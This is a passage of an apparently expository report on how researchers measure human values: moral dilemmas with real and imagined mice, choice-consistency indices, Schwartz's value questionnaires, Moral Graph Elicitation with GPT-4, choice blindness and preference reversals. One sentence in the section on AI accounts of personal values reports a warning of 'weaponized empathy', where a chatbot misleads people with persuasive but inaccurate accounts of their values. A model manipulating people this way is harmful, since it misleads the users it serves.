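The Moral Machine was about harm, which is less convenient to put at stake in an experiment than money. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) compared what people say they would do in a moral dilemma with what they do when they think it is real. In a laboratory, students were individually shown an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked.

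Of the 192 students who faced this situation, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students from the same course only read a description of the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it. Apparently some people who say they would not harm one animal to spare five will do it when the animals are in front of them.

All the students had also rated ten written dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one person to save several. For the imaginary mice, each extra point of approval for the sacrifice on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds that a student said they would press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14). For the real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn et al. concluded that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict behaviour.

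This claim is somewhat stronger than the data support. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply to critics, calculated that the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. But the test statistics in the original paper imply that the odds ratio for the real mice could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7. This range includes the hypothetical group's 2.14, so the written dilemmas may have predicted real and imagined choices equally well. The difference between 34% and 16% is better established.

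On average, the students were 55% sure that no shocks would follow, although only 12 were certain, and most reported feeling very uncomfortable. Bostyn et al. found that accounting for doubts about the shocks did not change the results. The students' responses to the written dilemmas did predict how uncomfortable they felt and how much they doubted their decision, which suggests that the ratings reflected part of their moral outlook even if they poorly predicted what the students would do.

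Bostyn et al. also describe an earlier experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in which people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in an imaginary one. The students with the mice looked more willing to minimise total harm when the situation was real, and FeldmanHall's subjects looked more selfish. Either shift would be hard to predict from the hypothetical answers alone.

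### Testing whether choices fit together

Economists can check real choices for carelessness without knowing what the subject wants, by looking for contradictions. Suppose coffee costs £1 and cake £2 a slice one week, and a nurse spends £10 on 2 coffees and 4 slices. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on 4 coffees and 2 slices. In the first week her second basket would have cost only £8, so she apparently prefers the first basket. In the second week the first basket would have cost £8, so she apparently prefers the second.

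The general test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, forbids cycles of this kind of any length. A cycle violates the axiom if the subject could have afforded every basket she rejected and at least one of them was strictly cheaper than the basket she chose instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* that a subject passes the test if and only if she behaves as though she were maximising some utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

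Most people break the rule at least once, so researchers measure how badly they break it. They usually shrink the budgets until the contradictions disappear, and the score is the fraction of the budget that remains. If the nurse's budgets shrink from £10 to £8, she could only just have afforded the baskets she rejected, so her choices no longer imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other. Her score is therefore 0.8. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

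*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used this index in a large experiment in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the subject divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. A computer set the terms of exchange between the accounts at random, and each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. The average score was 0.881. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, though it doesn't show that consistency made them richer.

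A high score doesn't show that the choices express values. A subject who puts all her tokens in the blue account every time because she likes blue never contradicts herself, so she scores 1, even though she could often have had a larger prize at the same odds by picking red. The perverse cake-hater from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gets the same score as the cake-lover, because they buy the same things. Chen and colleagues cite de Clippel and colleagues (2024), who found that real people with consistent choices often follow simple rules that only look like maximisation. They also cite Ariely and colleagues (2003), who found that an arbitrary number can shift what people will pay, after which they respond quite sensibly to changes in price and quantity.

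Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in one setting also do so in another. They scored how consistent 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain were in two years of meat and vegetable purchases, and in 22 rounds of a task like Choi's. The average scores were nearly the same, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but the correlation between customers' two scores was close to zero. If consistency reflected a general ability to act on one's values, customers who were more consistent in one setting should also have been more consistent in the other.

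The supermarket scores are not very reliable, however. When Chen and colleagues scored another group of regular customers on two separate pairs of years, the correlations between the two periods were only 0.11 to 0.19, so the scores can't correlate strongly with any other measure. They also shuffled each person's spending pattern across the budgets to see how someone would score if they ignored prices. In the experiment, 77% of people scored better than at least 95% of their own shuffles, compared with 23% in the supermarket. Much of the shopping may therefore have depended on the season, discounts or dinner guests. Someone who buys more meat for a party can look inconsistent even if their values are stable.

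Consistency across different experimental tasks was a little better. Among 302 other customers, scores for dividing money between two risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with scores for dividing money with a stranger and at 0.31 with scores for buying food. A researcher could reasonably distrust someone's answers in an experiment because of a very low score in that experiment, but a high score is much less informative.

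### Life, loyalty and the far future

Bostyn et al. used mice because no ethics board would let students give painful shocks to unwilling people. Using volunteers would change the dilemma, because someone who has agreed to the shock is no longer an innocent victim. Experiments on loyalty are similarly limited, because an experimenter can pay a subject to break a promise to a stranger but not to abandon a friend. Choices about the far future pose a practical problem, because nobody can deliver an outcome in the year 2300 and let the subject see it. A researcher could offer a real donation to an organisation that works on long-term risks, but the subject's choice would then also depend on whether she thinks the organisation is effective.

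In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) couldn't ask people to act against their deepest values. As a partial substitute, they offered them money to sign statements that contradicted those values. The 43 participants first chose one statement from each of 62 pairs, which ranged from being a Pepsi or Coke drinker to believing in God or being willing to kill an innocent person. The researchers then held a surprise auction using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, this time with participants as sellers. For each statement, participants could name a price from $1 to $100 for switching to the opposite, or refuse to sell. Two ten-sided dice determined the offer, and at the end each participant signed a printed list that included the statements they had switched to.

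Participants put an average of 59% of their statements up for sale. Most answers were either $1 or a refusal. Berns and colleagues treat the refusals as sacred values, meaning values that people won't trade for material benefits. When the researchers repeated the questions 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer on 96% of the items they had refused to sell. Participants explained 73% of their choices on those items in terms of right and wrong, compared with 28% of their choices on items they had been willing to sell.

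The refusals were consistent when repeated, but less money was at stake than it seems. Berns and colleagues paid each participant the average over all 62 items, so even a $100 sale added only about $1.60 to the final payment. Someone who refuses to sign away their belief in God for $1.60 might still accept a million dollars. Berns and colleagues doubt that a higher limit would have made much difference, because few participants named prices close to $100. Signing the list also didn't commit participants to anything, so agreeing to sell was weak evidence that a value was unimportant.

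For every pair of statements, more people sold in the auction than had said they would accept money when the question was hypothetical. This looks like hypothetical bias, with people overstating their integrity instead of their generosity. But people might sensibly have treated the two differently, because the hypothetical question was about giving up a belief for life and the auction only required a signature.

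Refusals also cause problems for methods that estimate trade-off rates. If the nurse would never miss her child's operation for any amount of overtime pay, no finite coefficient describes her, and the estimate will depend on the largest payment the researcher offered. Dropping her from the data would be worse, because the results would leave out the people who care most. The best option is to record the refusal as a separate kind of answer, as Berns and colleagues did, and to report the highest offer she turned down.

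When researchers can't offer people a real choice, they have to ask them what they would do. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for different values. Their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for the values they held sacred and 3.8 for the others. Participants risked nothing by giving a high rating, and no experiment can show how much the ratings overstate what they would do.

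## Questionnaires and interviews about values

Asking people about their values costs far less than staging a choice, and questions can cover subjects that are hard to stage, such as loyalty or the far future. Psychologists usually give everyone the same questionnaire and turn the answers into scores. More recently, researchers have had language models interview people and describe each person's values in full sentences.

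### Schwartz's theory and the portrait questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people in all cultures recognise the same ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. A later version of the theory divides these ten into 19 narrower values. In both versions, everyone holds all the values to some extent, but people differ in which ones they put first.

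Few people would say that kindness is unimportant to them, so ratings of abstract words may not distinguish between people very well. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents instead read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used a German version with 21 items, gives this example: "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." Respondents who say he is very much like them score high on self-direction. In the 57-item version, three portraits measure each of the 19 values.

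Some people say that nearly every portrait is similar to them, so researchers subtract each respondent's average answer from her scores. Suppose the nurse and a colleague both score 4.5 for security, but the nurse's answers average 4.0 over all the portraits and the colleague's average 5.0. After the correction, the nurse has +0.5 and the colleague −0.5, so security is one of the nurse's higher priorities and one of the colleague's lower ones. The corrected scores describe only priorities, because if the colleague really does care more about everything, the correction removes that difference along with her habit of agreeing.

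Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. The same action can often serve two neighbouring values, while opposite values tend to conflict. If the nurse left for a job abroad, she would serve stimulation and self-direction at the expense of security. Researchers often combine the values into four groups. Openness to change lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). The theory predicts that the correlation between two values falls as they get farther apart on the circle.

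This is hard to test because the correction itself produces negative correlations. It makes each person's scores add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one value forces the others down. Four equally variable scores will then correlate at −0.33 on average, whatever people are like. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports corrected correlations for a sample of Italians, which also average −0.33. But the pattern fits the theory, because the two opposing pairs correlate more negatively (−0.52 and −0.62) than the four neighbouring pairs (between −0.12 and −0.35).

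Researchers have found this structure in more than 70 countries. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 with the 57 portraits and found the 19 values and roughly the same circle. But a shared structure doesn't prove that people hold the values, because anyone who understands the portraits knows that obedience and tradition tend to go together.

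### Repeating the test and comparing countries

Two or three portraits can't measure a value very precisely. Researchers usually estimate reliability from how closely a person's answers to the portraits for the same value agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the German study, reliability ranged from 0.60 for tradition and conformity combined to 0.74 for hedonism. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* used the 57-item version and found reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature.

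Scores are also fairly stable over time. The Italian researchers questioned people twice during the pandemic, and the correlations between the two rounds were 0.71 to 0.78 for the four groups of values, with almost no change in the averages. Measurement error and real changes in people's values both lower these correlations, so the reliability is about 0.75 if nobody's values changed and higher if some people's did.

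*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 samples, found that people mostly keep their rank relative to others, even through potentially life-changing events. It cites a study in which new mothers moved towards conservation, but changes were generally small and rarely matched what theory predicted. Because people mostly kept their ranks, these small average changes are unlikely to hide large individual changes in opposite directions. So if one nurse's scores move sharply between two sittings, measurement error is the first thing to suspect. Real change is more plausible if her scores follow the pattern described in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026), where compatible values tend to rise when a value becomes more important to someone, and conflicting ones may fall.

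Comparing countries requires more than reliability. Answers to the portraits for a value must correlate in each country, and a given difference in the value must produce the same difference in answers everywhere, which researchers call metric invariance. To compare averages, they also need scalar invariance, meaning that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers in every country. Suppose a portrait about success sounds boastful in one language, and speakers of that language choose lower answers. A researcher could still study whether the more ambitious among them work longer hours, but a low average for achievement in their country would not show that people there are less ambitious. Subtracting each person's average answer would do little to correct this, because the bias affects only one portrait.

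The European Social Survey uses the 21-item version. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers could identify only seven distinct values with this version, after merging some neighbours on the circle. These seven had metric invariance but not scalar invariance, so comparisons of national averages may not be meaningful. An AI system that used such averages to treat Danish and Greek users differently could be responding to quirks of translation rather than differences in values.

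### How well scores predict behaviour

Earlier research usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour, according to Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.1 weak and one of 0.3 moderate. At 0.3, value scores account for 9% of the variation in behaviour (0.3²).

Some values relate to behaviour more strongly than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the behaviours that express them, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence relate only marginally to theirs. A single average would hide these differences. The meta-analysis in *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* instead compares the patterns of values behind prosocial and antisocial behaviour.

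Benevolence is among the weakest predictors of behaviour, possibly because nearly everyone claims to value it. This is awkward for anyone trying to align a system with human values. In the Italian sample, self-transcendence, which includes benevolence, averaged 5.13 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.63, while self-enhancement averaged 3.32 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Scores that vary so little can't explain much of the difference in people's behaviour. Norms could also weaken the link between benevolence and behaviour, since a hospital expects its nurses to help patients whatever the nurses value.

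Lee and colleagues propose that values relate more strongly to behaviour in people who consider them important. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found this pattern for behaviour one and two years later, in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. An observer can therefore predict more from a high score for tradition than from a low one. People who care little about tradition may still go to church, for the music or to please their parents.

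Much of this research measures behaviour by asking people about it, which probably inflates the correlations. People want to appear consistent, and *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values relate more closely to the behaviour people report than to their actual behaviour or to what others report about them. The questions about behaviour are also often very general. If a nurse says that she values kindness and that she often helps colleagues, both answers may just describe her self-image. For this reason, *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* suggests that even the weak to moderate correlations may be overestimates.

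### What measurement error can explain

Random error has the opposite effect and makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to what is being measured,

observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose the true correlation between benevolence and helping is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.5 for the measure of helping. The researcher would then see a correlation of about 0.32, which is 0.5 times the square root of 0.8 × 0.5. This is 0.68 short of a perfect correlation. Measurement error accounts for 0.18 of the shortfall, or roughly a quarter, and the rest is a real gap between the value and the behaviour.

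The questionnaire is unlikely to be the main source of error. Even with a reliability of 0.60, near the bottom of the ranges above, its correlation with perfectly measured behaviour would keep 77% of its size (√0.60). Measurements of behaviour can be much less reliable. Whether the nurse stays late on one Tuesday depends on how ill the patients are and when the last bus leaves, so a single evening might have a reliability of only 0.2. With a true correlation of 0.5 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.7, a researcher who watched each nurse for one evening would see a correlation of 0.19.

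Averaging over more evenings helps. The average of ten comparable evenings has a reliability of

(10 × 0.2)/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71

and the observed correlation rises to 0.35. So some of the apparent gap between values and behaviour comes from comparing a general value with a single act. This is limited comfort to the designer of an AI assistant, though, because the assistant has to deal with the nurse's decisions one at a time.

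The formula also corrects only for random error. If the nurse exaggerates her kindness both on the questionnaire and when she reports her behaviour, this raises the correlation, and the correction would inflate it further.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Even a perfectly measured high score for benevolence doesn't settle whether an assistant should encourage the nurse to take an extra shift. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* gives a similar example about honesty: one person who values it might attend to the strength of her evidence, and another to whether her words feel true to herself. In this 2024 paper, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for collecting values at this level of detail. They tried it with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, on 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

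The process starts with a contentious question that a user might put to a chatbot. Participants chose one of three: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The chatbot then interviewed participants about what it should consider when replying. Some began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The designers had told the chatbot to ask these participants what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. In each case it asked what the person paid attention to when choosing. It then checked that these considerations mattered in themselves and not just as means to an end.

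GPT-4 used the answers to write a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One item from the abortion question was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people in her life with more experience. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% of them ended up with a card.

GPT-4 then grouped related cards and wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The designers call a value wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for instance because it captures what mattered about the old value or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the designers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. For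 example, participants thought it wiser to help users express their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The designers used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages, to find the winning values. Suppose participants judge A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A. A has two wins and D has one, but a value's PageRank score also depends on the scores of the values it beat. With the usual settings, A scores 2.7 times as much as a value with no wins and D scores 3.3 times as much, so D comes first. This ranking assumes that wisdom is transitive, since nobody compared D with B or C.

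The designers hope such a ranking brings out the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one, and their most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The example is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and 78% of those 60 conversations led to other cards.

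Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1% of them felt well represented. The designers also showed participants their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. People who opened with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. These results all concern endorsement, the last of the four tests from the start of this report. They don't show whether a participant would produce the same card a week later or act on it.

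The designers also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. They mixed in cards from the other two questions and asked participants which were wise to use. Participants picked their own question's cards 38.2% of the time and the others 38.3%. The designers conclude that the values generalise. But the rates would also be similar if the cards were so agreeable that they seemed to suit any question, in which case they give less specific guidance than their format suggests.

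The 2024 paper does not present a trained model. The designers were fine-tuning one on a larger graph, but did not yet know whether users would prefer it.

### Accounts of one person's values

Other researchers have used language models to describe each person's values separately. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. Participants watched a simulated farmer move around four orchards with different owners, and explained whether it was being respectful. GPT-4 Turbo suggested a possible reason for their answers, such as whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other things to consider, such as whether the farmer stole apples or picked up rubbish. Participants could accept or reject the suggested reason and revise their earlier judgements.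 The system then asked about the cases where its predictions were least certain.

Nine more people used the system for ethical decisions by self-driving cars. In both studies, participants' definitions of good behaviour varied widely, and the system captured each person's definition significantly more accurately than simpler systems did.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used casual conversation instead of an interview about values. Twenty participants texted a chatbot for a month, averaging 159 exchanges each. In a two-hour session, they then judged the system's map of what mattered to them, its attempts to answer questions as they would, and its explanations. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Some liked having a "third-person mirror", but participants also complained that the AI read too much into what they had happened to mention, missed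 cultural nuances or fell back on stereotypes.

With so few participants, the share convinced in a larger group of similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The participants' conviction is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people often accept vague descriptions of their personality as specific to them. A useful control would be to also show each participant an account of a stranger, without saying which is which.

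Yun and colleagues compared the AI's account with a separate measure by having the AI predict participants' answers to Schwartz's 57 portraits. The predictions agreed moderately with participants' own scores, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Some of the disagreement may come from random error in the questionnaire. If its reliability is 0.75, even perfect measurements of everyone's values would correlate with its scores at only about 0.87 (√0.75). Random error is a less likely explanation for the consistent errors on self-direction and tradition.

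Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. A chatbot could do this by giving someone a persuasive but inaccurate account of their values.

### Who supplies the words

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model writes the card and the participant approves it. Because approving a fluent sentence is easier than writing a better one, the nurse might approve a card about being there for her patients when another interviewer would have led her to one about providing for her family. The stories add pressure to agree, because the designers had GPT-4 make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

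The designers acknowledge that model bias could affect the stories, and that more work is needed to learn how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. They are more confident about the cards because the interview draws on choices people have actually made, which they are less likely to have picked up from a speech or a slogan.

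Blair and colleagues defend including suggestions in the method because people may not know which features of a situation matter to them until someone points them out, and a few examples may not reveal those features. Their participants' definitions varied, which is some evidence that the model did not push everyone towards the same answer. It could still have pushed different people in different directions.

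An experimenter could measure this influence by varying the interviewer's suggestions as a frame, like the default option on a form. Suppose she randomly assigns nurses to an interviewer that suggests patients or one that suggests family, and 70% of the first group get a card about patients, compared with 40% of the second. The suggestion then determined the card for at least 30% of the nurses. The trial would not show whether the others already held their value or formed it during the interview.

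## Measuring values that people cannot put into words

An interviewer can only write down what the nurse manages to say. Several things can keep a value out of her answers, and each calls for a different experiment:

| Why she says nothing | Example | What an experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know her own reasons | She takes shifts when a certain colleague is on, but sincerely puts it down to the hours | Vary the colleague and the hours separately, and compare the effects with her explanation |
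| The value is too obvious to mention | She never lists "patients should be able to see their families" | Show her plans that violate it and see what she objects to |
| She has a feeling but no words for it | She is uneasy when doctors talk across an unconscious patient | Record the feeling when it happens, and find out which changes to the scene remove it |
| She can't admit to it | She gives more time to patients she likes | Let her answer without giving herself away |
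| She has no settled value yet | Nobody has ever asked whether she would want a ventilator after a severe stroke | Test whether different questions produce different answers |

These silences look the same to an observer. A promise of anonymity might help a nurse admit to having favourite patients, but it won't help a nurse who has never thought about who should get a ventilator.

Values that people leave unsaid because they seem obvious are probably the easiest to recover. An experimenter can ask a nurse what matters to her on a ward, write plans that satisfy everything on her list, and ask what is wrong with them. If one plan cuts infections by banning visitors, she will object at once, and the experimenter can add visits to the list. Eventually she will run out of new objections. If 30 plans in a row, drawn at random from a large set, draw no new objection, the experimenter can be 95%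 confident that fewer than about 10% of the plans in the set would draw one. This figure doesn't cover plans unlike any in the set, where overlooking a value would probably do the most damage.

Survey researchers use a technique called randomised response to measure things people won't admit. Suppose they want to know how many nurses give their favourite patients more time. Each nurse tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. She says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 65% of nurses say yes. About 50% say yes because they tossed heads, so the other 15% come from the half who answered truthfully, which means about 30% of nurses give their favourites more time. The method gives a figure only for the group, and it fails if nurses don't trust it enough to follow the instructions.

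### Reasons that people cannot see

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their choices, and explain those choices with the same common-sense theories an outsider would use. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked.

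The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer one pair, and the study doesn't show that they know as little about why they became nurses. But Nisbett and Wilson's argument suggests a useful control. An experimenter can show a stranger only the options a nurse had and ask the stranger to guess why she chose nursing. If the guess is as accurate as the nurse's own explanation, the experimenter learns nothing more from her explanation than from the guess.

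In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on 3 of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants praised features found only in the face they had not chosen.

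This effect is called choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* summarises comparisons of people's explanations for real and swapped choices, which found no significant difference in how certain, specific, emotional or complex the explanations were. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams, and the experimenters secretly turned a double-ended jar upside down before asking them to taste their favourite again. Hall, Johansson and a colleague later reported that people will even defend the opposite of a moral opinion they gave moments earlier.

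But people may notice more than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out that the original experiments counted a swap as detected only if participants mentioned it, and gave them no reason to do so. Participants might think they had picked the wrong card by accident, or not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Grassi and colleagues ran two computer versions, with 41 and 23 participants. In the first, participants chose between photographs of various subjects, and the computer swapped the chosen picture on 8 of 30 trials. It showed the result for five seconds before participants explained their choice, while a camera recorded their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the swaps.

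Participants in both experiments admitted noticing swaps they hadn't reported, and their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of hidden detection, which seems too strong for the pupil data because a brain can register something unexpected without the person knowing what it was. The comparisons between kinds of trial are also weak, since only 11 participants in the first experiment had data for unreported swaps. A swap that stays on a screen for five seconds is also easier to catch than a good card trick. The participants' admissions are better evidence, and they suggest that the famous 87% figure overestimates how often people truly fail to notice.

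Participants may invent reasons without knowing it because they don't notice the swap, or they may notice it and invent reasons to be polite. Under either interpretation, a fluent, detailed explanation is no evidence that the reasons in it caused the choice. Participants who are only being polite, however, could report their real reasons if the experimenter made it easy to object, for example by saying in advance that the computer sometimes makes mistakes.

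### Feelings without reasons

People can also be sure of a judgement but unable to defend it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy called this moral dumbfounding in a study of 30 students in 2000. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the experimenter reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many gave up their reasons but kept the judgement, and some said they just knew it was wrong.

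Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many people don't believe the story's assurance that nobody will be hurt. Someone who thinks sex between siblings usually ends badly has a reason for her judgement, even if the experimenter rejects it. Others think incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. After excluding people with either kind of reason, Royzman and colleagues found almost nobody who counted as dumbfounded.

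The critics are probably right that the original interviews exaggerated how often people have no reason for their judgements. But the students did struggle to argue their case, and an interviewer who recorded only the arguments they could defend would have missed a judgement they held firmly.

Experimenters can avoid the argument by using contrasting cases. They present two scenes that differ in a single feature, ask people to judge each, and repeat this with other features. For the story of Julie and Mark, one version might make them adopted siblings who grew up apart, and another might have them meet as adults without knowing that they were related. If people object much less to the first version than to the original, but not much less to the second, then shared genes matter more to them than a shared childhood or knowing about the relation.

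Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser used this method in 2006 to test three principles about harm. Participants judged it worse to harm someone by acting than by failing to act, worse to use harm as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and worse to harm someone through physical contact than without it. When Cushman and colleagues asked them to justify their judgements, participants generally appealed to action and contact, but not to the difference between means and side effects, even though their judgements had followed it.

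The experimenter can then write down the inferred rule and show it to the participant. Suppose the nurse's discomfort with bedside conversations disappears when the doctors first say the unconscious patient's name, but not when they lower their voices. The rule might be "treat people as present even when they can't respond". The experimenter would mix this with three rules inferred from other nurses, all equally well written, and ask her which one is hers. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so if 60% of nurses recognise their own rule, the rules capture something about them as individuals. A nurse's rule should also predict her judgements of scenes she hasn't seen.

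Some values may stay hidden because ordinary surveys give people no chance to express them. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions suit statements about cost and usefulness, and that people avoid saying a forest is sacred for fear of sounding flaky. Satterfield gave 60 people one of four short stories about logging in the Pacific Northwest and asked them to write about what they felt and why. Another 48 had to decide what should happen to a rare pine. Its bark would put half of leukaemia and lymphoma patients into remission, but harvesting it would wipe out the species.

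Satterfield found that tasks of this kind helped people express a wider range of values, particularly when the story was subtle and avoided controversy. Such tasks may help researchers measure values that people have but rarely discuss. But a story can also suggest new values to people, so a longer list doesn't prove that they held all of them beforehand.

### Answers that depend on the question

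If a person has no settled value, a researcher may have nothing to measure. Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views on this possibility in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). At one extreme, people have an answer ready for any question, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they hold a few basic values and must work out what these imply each time someone asks about something specific. Fischhoff thought ready answers were most likely on familiar matters where people have lived with the results of their choices.

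The best-known evidence that people make up preferences while answering comes from gambles. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the 1960s, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers there chose between pairs of bets such as these:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 in 12) | +9 chips |
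| Long shot | 79 chips (2 in 12) | 5 chips (10 in 12) | +9 chips |

Participants chose the safe bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

These gamblers' contradictory preferences could cost them money. Suppose one of them chooses the safe bet over the long shot but values the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for 12 chips, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet from him for 8. He has lost 4 chips without playing either bet. When Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this, some people kept losing money.

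In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them. The reversals persisted, and larger payoffs didn't eliminate them either. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People's final choices would look the same whether these markets helped them find out what they really preferred or trained them to be consistent.

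Most reversals come from how people set prices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1990 by also offering participants a sum of cash between their prices for the two bets. Participants who had priced the long shot above this sum but then chose the cash had overpriced the long shot. This overpricing explained nearly two-thirds of the reversals, and only 10% involved circular preferences. When people name a price, they seem to start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were harder to price, such as a dinner for two or a week of free films.

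Similar reversals affect choices that look much more like values. In one study, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would prefer the programme that saved more lives at the original figures. In another study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a good reason when they choose, and "it saves lives" is a very good one, but they calculate when they set an amount.

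A researcher who asks whether people put lives before money can get opposite answers by changing the form of the question. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that people who run surveys on such matters should work like architects, helping respondents build defensible values, rather than like archaeologists uncovering values that already exist.

Some values are more stable. *What's bad is easy* reports that people express disapproval of taboo acts consistently across several methods, even when they have to answer with an amount of money. The amount seems to measure how strongly they disapprove rather than a price at which they would trade. This fits with the students' refusal to change their minds about Julie and Mark. People may not need to calculate when they strongly disapprove of something, so the form of the question may have little effect on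 their answer.

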